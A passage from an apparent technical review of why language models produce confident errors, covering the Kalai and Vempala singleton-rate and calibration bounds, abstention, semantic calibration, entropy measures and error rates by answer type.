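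The model gives every date for an unknown person a probability of about 1 in 372,000, just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so it labels all the true dates for those people as errors. Those dates make up 49% of the training distribution and therefore 24.5% of the test. Because the model is calibrated, dates for unknown people also make up 49% of its output. Only one date in 365 is right, so nearly all of that 49% is false. The formula gives a lower bound on the error rate of 0.49 − 0.0055, or 48.5%, and the true rate is 48.9%.

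The factor of two appears because valid statements make up only half of the test. The inequality also holds if the model gives a false statement a probability above the threshold, because that statement adds more than 1/|*E*| to the error rate but only 1/(2|*E*|) to the misclassification rate.

The argument requires δ to be small, and Kalai and colleagues explain why it should be after pretraining. If we multiply the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a number *s*, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still sum to one, the slope of the loss at *s* = 1 has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change in *s* lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

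### Facts that appear once

Nobody can calculate err_iiv for a real model on all plausible statements. Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem relies instead on the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, which can be counted, at least in principle.

The idea comes from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If you remove one statement at random from a large collection, the chance that the rest lacks its fact equals the share of statements whose fact occurs exactly once. The chance that a new statement from the same source contains a fact missing from the collection is about the same. So if 20% of the statements contain facts that occur only once, about 20% of new statements will contain facts that are not in the collection.

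Kalai and Vempala combine this estimate with calibration. A calibrated model produces new facts about as often as the source does, but it has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, so most of what it produces there is false. In their simplest version, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; \text{one-off share} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

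where *n* is the number of training documents. The theorem covers a model that writes without a prompt and has no option to abstain.

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues adds prompts and abstention. It calls a question a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data with an answer other than "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. For facts with no pattern to learn, the bound, again with a probability of at least 99%, is

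$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |*E*_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. For a birthday it is 364.

In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays. Of these, 80 million repeat the birthdays of a million well-known people, and each of the other 20 million is the only mention of somebody's birthday, perhaps in an obituary, so the singleton rate is 0.2. Subtracting the term for wrong answers (2/364, or 0.0055) and the term for sample size (0.0146) gives a lower bound on the error rate of about 18.0% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate below about 20.1% with these numbers,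 so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the sample-size term grows to 0.118 and the bound drops to 7.7%. With 10,000 statements, the bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out any error rate. The rule that 20% singletons means 20% errors is reliable only for very large collections.

The singleton rate is a share of statements, so it can be 20% in this example even though 95% of the people mentioned appear only once. The model's errors need not be about those people. It could memorise all 20 million one-off birthdays and still face the bound, because the singletons are used to estimate how often it will have to deal with people it has never seen.

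The error rate here is also an average over the same mix of questions as in the training data, most of which are about well-known people. UnseenQA contains only questions about facts missing from the training data, so a singleton rate of 20% doesn't predict the error rate on them. A model that always answers them should be wrong almost every time.

The birthday example depends on the 2025 theorem. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term in the 2023 bound would be 300/364, or about 0.82, which is far more than a singleton rate of 0.2. The corresponding term in the 2025 bound is only 0.0055. The 2023 theorem suits facts with an enormous number of plausible alternatives, such as complete sentences about who ate what, where and why.

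### The test with a real birthday

DeepSeek-V3 had already been trained beyond the base model to act as an assistant when it gave Kalai and colleagues three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. The dates show that a model can still give uninformed answers after this training, even when explicitly asked to abstain. They cannot confirm a theorem about models that have only been pretrained.

The three different dates fit a broad answer prior. If a model chose evenly among 365 dates, three attempts would give three different ones 99% of the time. But a prior that favoured a few dozen dates would usually give three different ones too, so three attempts are weak evidence of the prior's shape.

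### What the argument assumes

The bound on birthdays holds for facts with no pattern. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has a single correct answer, that this answer is equally likely to be any member of a fixed set, and that no answer gives any information about another. Birthdays nearly meet these conditions. For many other facts there are clues, such as a surname that suggests a country of birth, and a model that uses them can beat the bound. Arithmetic is the opposite of a patternless fact, since a model can learn the rule and apply it to sums it has never seen.

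The theorem also assumes that every training statement is true, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the training data contains questions and answers in the same proportions as the test. The last assumption is unrealistic for a base model, which is trained mostly on ordinary documents. The researchers argue that errors in the text, varied wording and unfamiliar prompts would probably raise a model's error rate, so the simplified case should understate the problem. This seems right for false training text, but the theorem does not prove it for unfamiliar prompts.

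Calibration is harder to check. Kalai and Vempala assume the model is calibrated over facts, regardless of wording, and concede that measuring this may be intractable because a fact can be worded in so many ways. Much of the evidence that base models are calibrated comes from multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. The 2025 paper requires less calibration, since δ involves only one threshold, but it must still assume that each fact has one fixed form. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship between errors, singletons and calibration.

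Language models are notorious for inventing references, even though titles should have a low singleton rate. Publishers and authors advertise their work, so most titles should appear several times in a large collection of text. These errors don't contradict a lower bound, which allows for other causes, but they show that the singleton rate is a poor guide to some of the errors people notice most. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database, and so make errors even on facts that appear repeatedly in its training data. Faulty storage may well cause more of a base model's mistakes on ordinary trivia questions than missing facts do.

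### Would a model that could decline escape the bound?

It would, because declining changes δ. In the small world of 1,000 people, five models show how this works.

| Model | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows no birthdays and answers 98% of the time | 0.98 | 0 | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Knows 500 and answers 98% of the time for everyone | 0.49 | 0 | 48.5% | 48.9% |
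| Knows 500 and always declines for the rest | 0.49 | 0.49 | none | 0% |
| Knows none and always declines | 0.98 | 0.98 | none | 0% |
| Knows 500 and otherwise answers "1 January" 98% of the time | 0.49 | 0.49 | none | 48.9% |

A model that knows 500 birthdays and declines to answer about everyone else makes no errors. It is miscalibrated by 0.49, because "I don't know" is far more common in its output than in the text, and this cancels the whole lower bound on errors. Kalai and colleagues accept this under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". They describe a program with a database of questions and a calculator that answers what it can and otherwise replies "I don't know". In a summary of the paper, they again reject the claim that such errors are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

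The theorem shows that declining whenever a fact is missing conflicts with predicting the text, which is what pretraining rewards. A model that began declining this way during pretraining would have a higher loss, and further training would undo the change. The theorem does not show that a base model is unable to decline. Later stages of training can use a different objective, though many of the tests developers use to compare models also reward guessing.

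The 2026 version of the paper rejects the conjecture that adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would solve the problem, because the bound already allows for plenty of abstentions in the data. A calibrated model abstains as often as the training text does, so as long as the text also contains answers to some questions about facts the model hasn't seen, the model will answer some of those questions too. Also, a forum user who writes "I don't know" is reporting their own ignorance, which carries no information about which facts are missing from the model's training data.

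Two other ways of avoiding errors are impractical. If all text were true, a model that matched the distribution of text perfectly would never state a falsehood, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it would need a prohibitive amount of training data. A model that repeated its training documents word for word would also make no errors, but it would fail at prediction because it would give no probability to new text.

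The last row of the table shows that giving up calibration does not by itself reduce errors. A model that answers "1 January" for almost every stranger is badly calibrated, so the theorem sets no minimum for its error rate, but it is wrong as often as the model that spreads its guesses. Greedy decoding has a similar effect, since it replaces a spread of dates with a single one. The bound formally applies to a model whose output follows its own probabilities, such as one sampled at a temperature of 1.

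In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that facts are rare among possible statements and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. They prove that a model that innovates will make errors with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and that a model that makes errors must be innovating. For example, if new birthdays make up 10% of a model's output and one in 365 of them is right, false birthdays should make up about 9.97% of its output.

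Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate errors once a model innovates, although it can give the model fewer occasions to innovate. Their bound doesn't weaken as the amount of training text grows. One version of the Kalai and Vempala bound does, and for birthdays it rules nothing out after a few hundred statements.

A stock reply such as "I don't know" already occurs in the training text, so a model that gives it is not producing anything new. The framework fits question answering only roughly, because it has no prompts and gives abstention no special status, but it helps show that an uninformed answer requires the model to produce a specific claim it never saw. Calibration is one reason a base model does so.

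### Names are as arbitrary as dates

All of this, including the bound, applies to names as much as to numbers and dates. A stranger's mother could have almost any name, just as a stranger could have almost any birthday, and a model that has seen neither cannot work them out.

A guess at a full name is, if anything, slightly more likely to be wrong than a guess at a birthday. A birthday guess is right once in 365 times, while a name guess might be right once in 100,000, which gives error rates of 99.7% and 99.999%. UnseenQA would not show this difference because it counts every specific answer as a failure.

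The few examples in these papers also include several invented answers that are not numbers. Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. None gave the right title or year, and two named the wrong university. In the 2026 version, three newer chat models each gave a different wrong expansion of the abbreviation "PGGB". These are single questions to tuned models, so they can't show which type of answer models get wrong more often, but they give no reason to think models are reliable on names and titles.

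Kalai and Vempala extend their theorem to several types of fact, calculating a separate bound for each type from the share of its facts that appear only once in the training data. If that share were higher for birthdays than for birthplaces, a model would have to make more errors on birthdays across an ordinary mix of people. This cannot explain a gap on UnseenQA, where every fact is missing from the training data, whatever its type.

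In the theory, a difference between types of answer could also arise from how often the training text says "I don't know". The 2025 model of arbitrary facts gives each question its own probability of receiving an answer in that text instead. If that probability were 99% for questions about birth years and 90% for questions about people's mothers, a calibrated base model would abstain ten times as often on the questions about mothers. Kalai and colleagues take these probabilities as given and offer no reason why they should vary with the type of answer.

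The theory also does not cover a gap that comes from loops and blank answers, both of which UnseenQA scores in a model's favour. Kalai and colleagues consider only plausible statements, and when they extend the theorem to nonsense, they count nonsense as an error.

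## Do the model's probabilities show that it is guessing?

Suppose someone asks a base model for the birth year of Noah Catherine Cooper, one of the invented people in UnseenQA. The model has no fact to recall, so its answer prior decides how likely each year is. In this made-up example, the model always replies with a year, and its probabilities look like this:

| Decade | Each year | Whole decade |
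|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1950s | 1% | 10% |
| 1960s | 1.5% | 15% |
| 1970s | 2% | 20% |
| 1980s | 6% for 1985, 3% for the others | 33% |
| 1990s | 1.2% | 12% |
| 2000s | 0.5% | 5% |

Greedy decoding always prints "1985" for Cooper, just as it always prints "1867" for Marie Curie, a year to which the same model might assign a 98% probability. Sampling at a temperature of 1 shows the difference. Ten samples for Curie would nearly all be 1867, while ten samples for Cooper would be scattered over several decades, with a 54% chance that none would be 1985.

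Sampling can reveal a guess only if the model spreads its probability over several answers when it lacks a fact. The evidence that models do this comes mostly from calibration tests on real questions.

### Measuring answers that cannot be right

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, but no answer about Cooper's birth year can be correct. If a researcher asked for the birth years of 1,000 invented people, the model's accuracy would be zero, and its expected calibration error would equal its average confidence. That error would be 0.06 if the model's top year always had a probability of 6%, and 0.90 if it always had 90%. A researcher can measure calibration on real but obscure people, because their birth years exist even if the model never saw them. UnseenQA's questions about the Paris Games now have answers too, so a researcher could score the old models' probabilities as forecasts.

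For invented people, researchers can still measure how widely the model spreads its answers. The usual measure is entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i*, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy, measured here in bits, is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it rises by one bit each time the number of equally likely answers doubles. The model's probabilities for Cooper's birth year have an entropy of 5.84 bits, the same as an even spread over about 57 years. For Curie, the entropy is only 0.23 bits if the model divides the remaining 2% evenly among 20 other years.

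A simpler measure is the chance that two samples match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 2.1% for Cooper and 96% for Curie. This measure differs from UnseenQA's consistency score, which depends on whether a model picks its earlier answer from a list.

Both measures usually rely on a limited number of samples, which can make the model seem more confident in a guess than it is. With ten samples, the share of the most common year can't be lower than 10%, although the true figure for Cooper is 6%. With 50 samples, some year will appear at least four times about 75% of the time, which gives a measured confidence of 8% or more.

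High entropy doesn't always mean ignorance either, because some questions have many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that chose an integer from that range at random would have an entropy of 6.64 bits, higher than for Cooper's birth year, but would be right about three-quarters of the time. Different wordings of the same answer also raise the entropy unless the researcher groups them before calculating it.

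### From lettered options to meanings

Because of that second problem, Kadavath and colleagues doubted in 2022 that calibration would extend to open questions. They tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples. But they did not expect a model to give calibrated responses without seeing the options first.

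Visible options also make the task easier because the model only has to compare a few candidates. To test whether models could judge each option separately, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last one with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and putting 20 examples in the prompt did not help. Good calibration on a list of options is therefore weak evidence that a model would detect that every candidate is wrong, as in Cooper's case.

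Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, deal with paraphrases by adding up the probabilities of all the strings that have the same meaning. If *z* is a possible reply to question *x*, and *B* is a function that sorts replies into meanings, then the probability of meaning *k* is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

For example, the 6% for 1985 might consist of 4% for "1985" and 2% for "She was born in 1985." The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely meaning, and its answer counts as correct if that meaning matches the true one. The model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence *c*,

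$$\Pr(\text{top meaning is correct} \mid \text{its probability is } c) = c$$

The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1. They measured confidence by how much the replies agreed, using the share that had the most common meaning.

### Why pretraining should calibrate meanings

The pretraining loss is not defined in terms of meanings, so a base model would not obviously be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if a model were badly calibrated, there would still be an easy way to improve it.

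Suppose that a model has 70% confidence in its top answer on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. If it lowered the probability of every string with that meaning until the total was 60%, and scaled up the rest, its average loss on those questions would fall by

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. Their argument resembles the one Kalai and colleagues use for a single threshold, but covers every level of confidence.

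The next step is to assume that pretraining probably finds improvements that are easy for the model to learn, though it may miss difficult ones. Developers also watch the loss on text outside the training set and stop before it starts to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is why language models tend to be better calibrated than image classifiers, which developers often continue to train after that point.

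Whether an adjustment is easy depends on what the model can work out before it starts to write. It produces one token at a time, so it can't change the probability of a meaning directly. It has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 + (f - 1)\,g$$

and rescale. Here *f* is the factor by which it wants to change the weight of the top meaning, and *g* is the chance that the reply will end up with that meaning if this token comes next.

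In the Cooper example, suppose the model writes 1985 as "198" followed by "5", and needs to halve the weight of that year. Years beginning with "198" have 33% of the weight and 1985 has 6%, so *g* is 6/33, or 0.18, and the weight of "198" drops from 33% to 30%. "197" can't lead to 1985, so its weight stays the same. After "198", the model halves the weight of "5" and leaves the other digits alone. This requires the model to represent, from the first token, how likely it is to end up at 1985, but not which year is correct.

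The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a base model can estimate the spread of its own answers from the question alone. This should be possible for a question about a birth year but harder for a long calculation, where the model may be unable to predict its final answer until it has written out the steps. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which optimises something other than the prediction loss.

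Only the equivalence between calibration and the loss has a complete proof. Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker results for the other steps and rely on experiments to support the whole chain.

### What the experiments found

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of the four datasets, GSM8K contains primary-school mathematics problems and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level ones. The other two are TriviaQA and SimpleQA, whose creators picked factual questions that are hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Every prompt included five solved examples. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after writing out their reasoning.

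Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, and a model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, saw calibration improve with size on multiple-choice questions, although the two studies measure different things.

Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were poorly calibrated because they were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, even when it had only a modest lead over the others. When a model reasons first, its samples can therefore be scattered across different answers even though the most common one is correct.

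The researchers also tested the explanation more directly by training five Qwen2.5 base models a little further, each to predict the spread of its own final answers to GSM8K questions without writing anything else first. The harder this was for a model to learn, the larger its calibration error tended to be. The worst cases were the runs with written reasoning and the smallest model answering in full sentences.

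The SimpleQA results are the closest of these to the Cooper example. If a small base model gets 5% of such questions right and is well calibrated, its average confidence must also be about 5%, so it can't be giving a 90% probability to most of its wrong answers. So when base models lack a fact about a real subject, they seem to spread their probability as the example assumes.

None of these calibration results measures how widely a model spreads its probability across answers about invented people. The theory applies to questions that resemble the pretraining text, and these questions may resemble it, since a model may treat an invented name much like an obscure real one. But an odd name could also make the spread wider or narrower.

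Nakkiran and colleagues also expect exceptions where the training text is misleading. For example, they say base models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger models were well calibrated on it, but those models were shown the answer options.

### Exact day, year or decade

Most people would agree on which replies mean the same thing when the answer is a name. But dates and numbers can be given at different levels of precision, and the level chosen changes every measure of uncertainty.

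Suppose that the question is now "When was Noah Catherine Cooper born?" and the model replies with full dates. The probability of each year stays the same, and the model treats every day within a year as equally likely. A researcher could group the same samples in four ways:

| Grouping | Probability of top answer | Entropy | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 0.016% | 14.4 bits | 0.006% |
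| Year | 6% | 5.8 bits | 2.1% |
| Decade | 33% | 2.5 bits | 20% |
| 1900s or 2000s | 95% | 0.3 bits | 90.5% |

The model has the same information in every row. It has no information about which day Cooper was born, but it gives a 95% probability that she was born in the 1900s, presumably because most people with similar names in its training data were. That answer is uninformed too, since Cooper doesn't exist.

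The choice matters for any rule that uses agreement to decide when to abstain. Suppose a program draws ten samples and answers only if at least five match. Asked for Cooper's birth year, it would answer about once in 5,000 attempts. If it grouped the samples by decade, it would answer about a quarter of the time. If it grouped them by century, it would never abstain, because with only two centuries to choose from, at least five samples must always match.

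A model can also be calibrated for one grouping of answers and not for another. Suppose it gives each of a group of obscure real people a 20% chance of having been born in 1980 and a 33% chance of having been born in the 1980s. If 4% of them were born in 1980 and a third were born in that decade, the model is badly overconfident about the year but calibrated about the decade.

Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to standardise the replies to trivia questions. They instructed it to write full dates as year, month and day, but to leave a month or a year as it was if the reply gave nothing more. The second model then judged whether two replies agreed. If a base model alternated between "1990" and "1 August 1990", its replies could therefore count as one meaning or two, depending on the question and the second model's judgement.

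Allowing a margin of error would suit numbers better in some ways, but it doesn't sort answers into separate groups. If answers within two years of each other count as the same, 1985 matches 1987 and 1987 matches 1989, but 1985 doesn't match 1989. A researcher using a margin has to measure something else, such as the probability that a sample falls within two years of the top answer, which is 18% for Cooper.

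### Wrong answers held with high certainty

A calibrated model still makes confident mistakes. If it gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, about 100 of them will be wrong, and sampling repeatedly will not reveal most of these errors because the model will usually repeat the same answer.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers by whether the model knows the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. It uses "uninformed guess" only for wrong answers given with high certainty and without the relevant knowledge. Cooper's 1985 has a probability of 6%, so it would count as "informed hedging" instead, even though greedy decoding outputs it without any hedge.

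A model could also give a confident answer about an invented name. Asked when a physicist called "Marie Curry" was born, it might put most of its probability on 1867, because the name is so close to Marie Curie's. Its entropy would be low and its samples would agree, but the answer would be just as uninformed as the one for Cooper.

Simhi and colleagues studied different cases, in which the model gives a wrong answer with high certainty although it knows the right one. They tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer in all six attempts, one greedy and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They then changed the wording around the question. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B first correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "the Arctic fox" when the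 prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

An error counted as certain if the model's certainty was above the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were certain. These percentages exclude errors made when the model did not know the answer, so they don't directly measure how often a base model is certain of its answer about an invented person.

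These figures don't contradict the calibration results either. A calibration test measures how many of the answers at a given confidence are wrong, while these figures show how many of the wrong answers have high confidence. What counts as "high" also depends on the cut-off. For the base version of Mistral, about 20% of these errors had a probability of 0.5 or more.

Errors that the model made with high probability were more likely than other errors to recur when the prompt changed. Simhi and colleagues compared base Mistral's high-probability errors on Natural Questions under different prompts. The overlap between two prompts was about 41%, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Rewording the question is therefore a poor way to catch these errors.

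### Why the measures disagree

The share of errors that count as certain depends heavily on the measure. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, it was 39.6% using the probability of the first token and 20.0% using semantic entropy, which is the entropy of sampled answers grouped by meaning.

First-token probability is particularly likely to overstate a model's certainty about years. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the first token of "1985" is "1". In the Cooper example, 95% of the probability is on years that begin with "1", so the answer would look almost certain by this measure even though the year itself has only 6%. Simhi and colleagues also used the gap between the two most likely first tokens, which would be 90 percentage points here. First names are less likely to cause this problem because they often begin with a more distinctive token. An apparent difference in certainty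 between years and names could therefore come from how the model splits them into tokens.

P(True) is the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is true, and it doesn't use the spread directly. When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers with no examples in the prompt, P(True) was often close to 50% and poorly calibrated. The models did better on short questions when the prompt also included five of their own samples. In the Cooper example, those samples might be 1985, 1962, 1978, 1991 and 1983, so the prompt would show the disagreement.

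Another method is to predict whether the model will be right before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly, with targets based on 30 sampled answers per question. The largest model's estimates were well calibrated on new trivia questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it estimated its chance of being right at 18%, which rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. But when it was trained only on trivia, its estimates were often badly calibrated on other tasks.

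This estimate may partly measure how hard a question looks to any model. To test this, the researchers trained two models of the same size on different text. On trivia questions that only the first model answered correctly, it gave itself an average 46% chance of being right, compared with 41% on those that only the second answered correctly. The second model showed a similar difference in the other direction. So the estimates contained only a little information about what each model knew. For invented people, a general sense that a name is obscure might be enough to produce a low estimate.

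### Calibration on numbers and dates alone

The studies described here do not show whether base models are worse calibrated on recalled numbers and dates than on names. Nakkiran and colleagues report results by dataset and response style, without separating the trivia answers by type. Simhi and colleagues report certainty by model, dataset and measure.

Calibration results for a whole dataset could hide overconfidence about one kind of answer, such as years. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 70% confidence and 700 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. If 100 of the answers are years and only 40 of those are right, the model is badly overconfident about years. The overall figure is still 70% because 660 of the other 900 answers, or 73%, are right.

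The mathematics datasets provide some evidence about numbers. Base models were well calibrated on GSM8K problems, which have numerical answers, when they answered immediately. But a model can partly calculate those answers from the question, unlike a stranger's birth year. The result still shows that answering with a number does not by itself ruin a base model's calibration.

The theory also gives a reason to expect good calibration on dates. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated on several kinds of question at once if it can easily tell them apart. The phrase "in what year" clearly marks a question as asking for a date, so pretraining should be able to correct overconfidence about years without affecting other answers. A direct test would separate the trivia questions by answer type and score the dates at more than one level of precision.

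## Why might numbers and dates differ from people and places?

Most of the base models in the UnseenQA test were more likely to give a specific answer when the answer had to be a number or a time. The test cannot show why, because its answer types differ in several ways. Numbers and years have a short, fixed form, and their plausible values often fall in a narrow range. A person's name gives fewer clues to a wedding date than to a birthplace. Some numbers also belong to only one subject, which makes them hard to learn from a general pattern.

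A short form could make a model answer more readily, while a lack of clues would make its answers less accurate. UnseenQA measured only how readily models answered. Most other research on answer types measures accuracy on real facts, usually with tuned models, so it is only indirect evidence about the UnseenQA result.

### Short answers in a fixed form

A base model may produce fewer repetitive loops and blank answers when a question asks for a year, because almost any sensible continuation is four digits. If that is the whole explanation, explicit statements such as "I don't know" should be equally common for every type of answer.

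The form of an answer could also affect explicit admissions, because greedy decoding picks one token at a time. Suppose a model gives "unsure" a probability of *u* as its first token and otherwise answers the question. Let *s* be the share of those answers that begin with the most common first token. Greedy decoding prints "unsure" only if *u* is greater than *s*(1 − *u*), which is the same as

$$u > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

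In the example of Noah Catherine Cooper's birth year, 95% of the model's probability was on years that begin with "1". If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, the first token "1" covers 95% of the answers, and "unsure" needs a probability of more than 49% to be the most likely first token. For the name of Cooper's mother, the most common first token might cover only 3% of the answers, and then "unsure" needs just 2.9%. A model that gave "unsure" a probability of 20% on both questions would print a birth year but decline to name the mother. It would look more cautious about people even though it gave "unsure" the same probability both times.

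The size of this effect depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If it writes the first three digits of a year as one token, the leading token for Cooper is "198", with 33%, and the threshold drops to 25%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would remove the effect, because the model would answer "unsure" 20% of the time on both questions. So if greedy decoding causes the gap between answer types, the gap should shrink under sampling.

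Some evidence suggests that models' wrong answers still have the expected form. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) compares people's mistakes with those of language models. It examines 375 false answers to questions about numbers from the HaluEval dataset, most of which had as many digits as the correct answer. It also examines 245 false answers from JTruthfulQA, a Japanese question set. In many of those, the model had replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister of Japan with another.

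So models seem to preserve the form of names as well as numbers, which gives no reason to think numbers are special. The HaluEval result is also weak evidence, because HaluEval deliberately induced a model to write convincing errors, and a false number is more convincing when it has the right number of digits.

### A narrow range of plausible values

Someone guessing how many siblings a stranger has can say "one" or "two" and will often be right. Suppose "two" is right 30% of the time, while a guess at the full name of the stranger's mother is right once in 100,000 attempts. A model that abstained whenever the probability of its answer was below 10% would answer the question about siblings and decline the one about the mother.

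It is unclear whether base models have such a threshold, but the range of values could also affect how people write about facts they don't know, and so what the training text contains. A writer who does not know exactly when someone was born can still write "around 1950" or "in the 1950s", but one who does not know the name of someone's mother cannot approximate it, and is more likely to leave it out or say that it is unknown. The training text might then contain fewer admissions of ignorance about dates than about names, and a base model would learn to decline less often when asked for a date. This is speculation, and checking it would mean counting such admissions in a large collection of text.

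If the range of plausible answers is what matters, its size should affect how readily base models answer more than whether the answer is a number or a name. They should answer more readily about a stranger's number of siblings than about the exact population of the stranger's home village, though both are numbers. They should also readily name the continent where the stranger was born, because there are so few.

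The number of plausible answers to a question about a date depends on how precise the answer must be. A living adult's birth year has fewer than 100 plausible values, but a full date of birth has about 30,000, far more than the number of countries. A narrow range of plausible answers can therefore explain a readiness to give years and small counts, but not a readiness to give exact dates.

### Clues in a person's name

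The name Agnieszka Kowalczyk suggests that a person was born in Poland, but it gives almost no information about her wedding date. A model might reasonably put 80% of its probability on Poland as her country of birth and less than 0.1% on any single wedding date. When researchers test models on real people, answers about birthplaces should therefore be more accurate than answers about dates.

But this explanation seems to predict the opposite of the UnseenQA results. A clue in a name makes the leading answer more probable, so if it affects whether a model answers at all, it should make the model more likely to name a place. Most base models were instead more likely to give numbers and times. Clues in names could therefore explain why models make more mistakes about real dates, but not why base models decline questions about numbers and times less often when they know nothing.

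Places and dates also differ less than the Polish example suggests. First names go in and out of fashion, so someone called Ethel was probably born much earlier than someone called Jayden. A surname often hints at a parent's surname. None of the studies in this section varies the clues in a name while keeping the question the same.

### Values that belong to one subject

Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, argue that language models are good at capturing properties with few possible values, such as nationality or the language a person speaks. They expect errors when a value is rare or belongs to only one subject, and also for many numerical properties, because their values are spread widely. In their example, GPT-3 gave the address of the Turing Institute in London as "Dilly's Den" instead of 96 Euston Road. They suspect the wrong street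 name comes from Piccadilly Circus.

Razniewski and colleagues call a value that occurs with only one subject a singleton. Kalai and colleagues apply the word to questions, so a fact can meet one definition but not the other. If an obituary contains the only mention of a villager's birthday, the question is a singleton for Kalai and colleagues, but the date is not one for Razniewski and colleagues because millions of other people share it.

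Uniqueness is a poor explanation for a gap between years and names. Many people share a birth year, while the full name of someone's mother may occur with only one family, so if uniqueness caused the errors, we would expect more of them about mothers than about birth years. The argument fits numbers such as the exact population of a village much better. It also concerns how often models make errors, not how readily they answer, so like the argument about clues, it does not directly explain the UnseenQA result.

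The version of GPT-3 that Razniewski and colleagues used was a base model, and it named people who did not exist. Alan Turing never married, but the model's most likely continuation of "Alan Turing married" was "Sara Lavington", with a probability of 21%. For "Alan Turing and his wife", it was "Sara Turing", his mother's name. The model completed a sentence about the first woman on the moon with Sally Ride and Eileen Collins, two astronauts who never went there. These are single examples in a position paper, without measured error rates, and an unfinished sentence leaves little room to decline. But they show a base model supplying names much as it might supply an unknown date.

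### Do models make more errors about numbers and dates?

In the best recent comparison by type of fact, dates and relationships were about equally difficult. For *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected a large set of facts from Wikidata, a structured database, and linked many of them to Wikipedia passages. To test recall, they sampled 2,000 facts, 500 for each of four types, and turned them into questions such as "When was Albert Einstein born?", which the models had to answer without supporting text. The paper gives results by type for GPT-4o, a tuned model, on English facts. The last column of this table is calculated from the others.

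| Type of fact | Wrong | Correct | Declined | Declined, as a share of all replies that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.4% | 7% |
| People and organisations | 31.7% | 65.8% | 2.5% | 7% |
| Measurements | 16.5% | 80.9% | 2.6% | 14% |
| Places | 12.8% | 84.8% | 2.4% | 16% |

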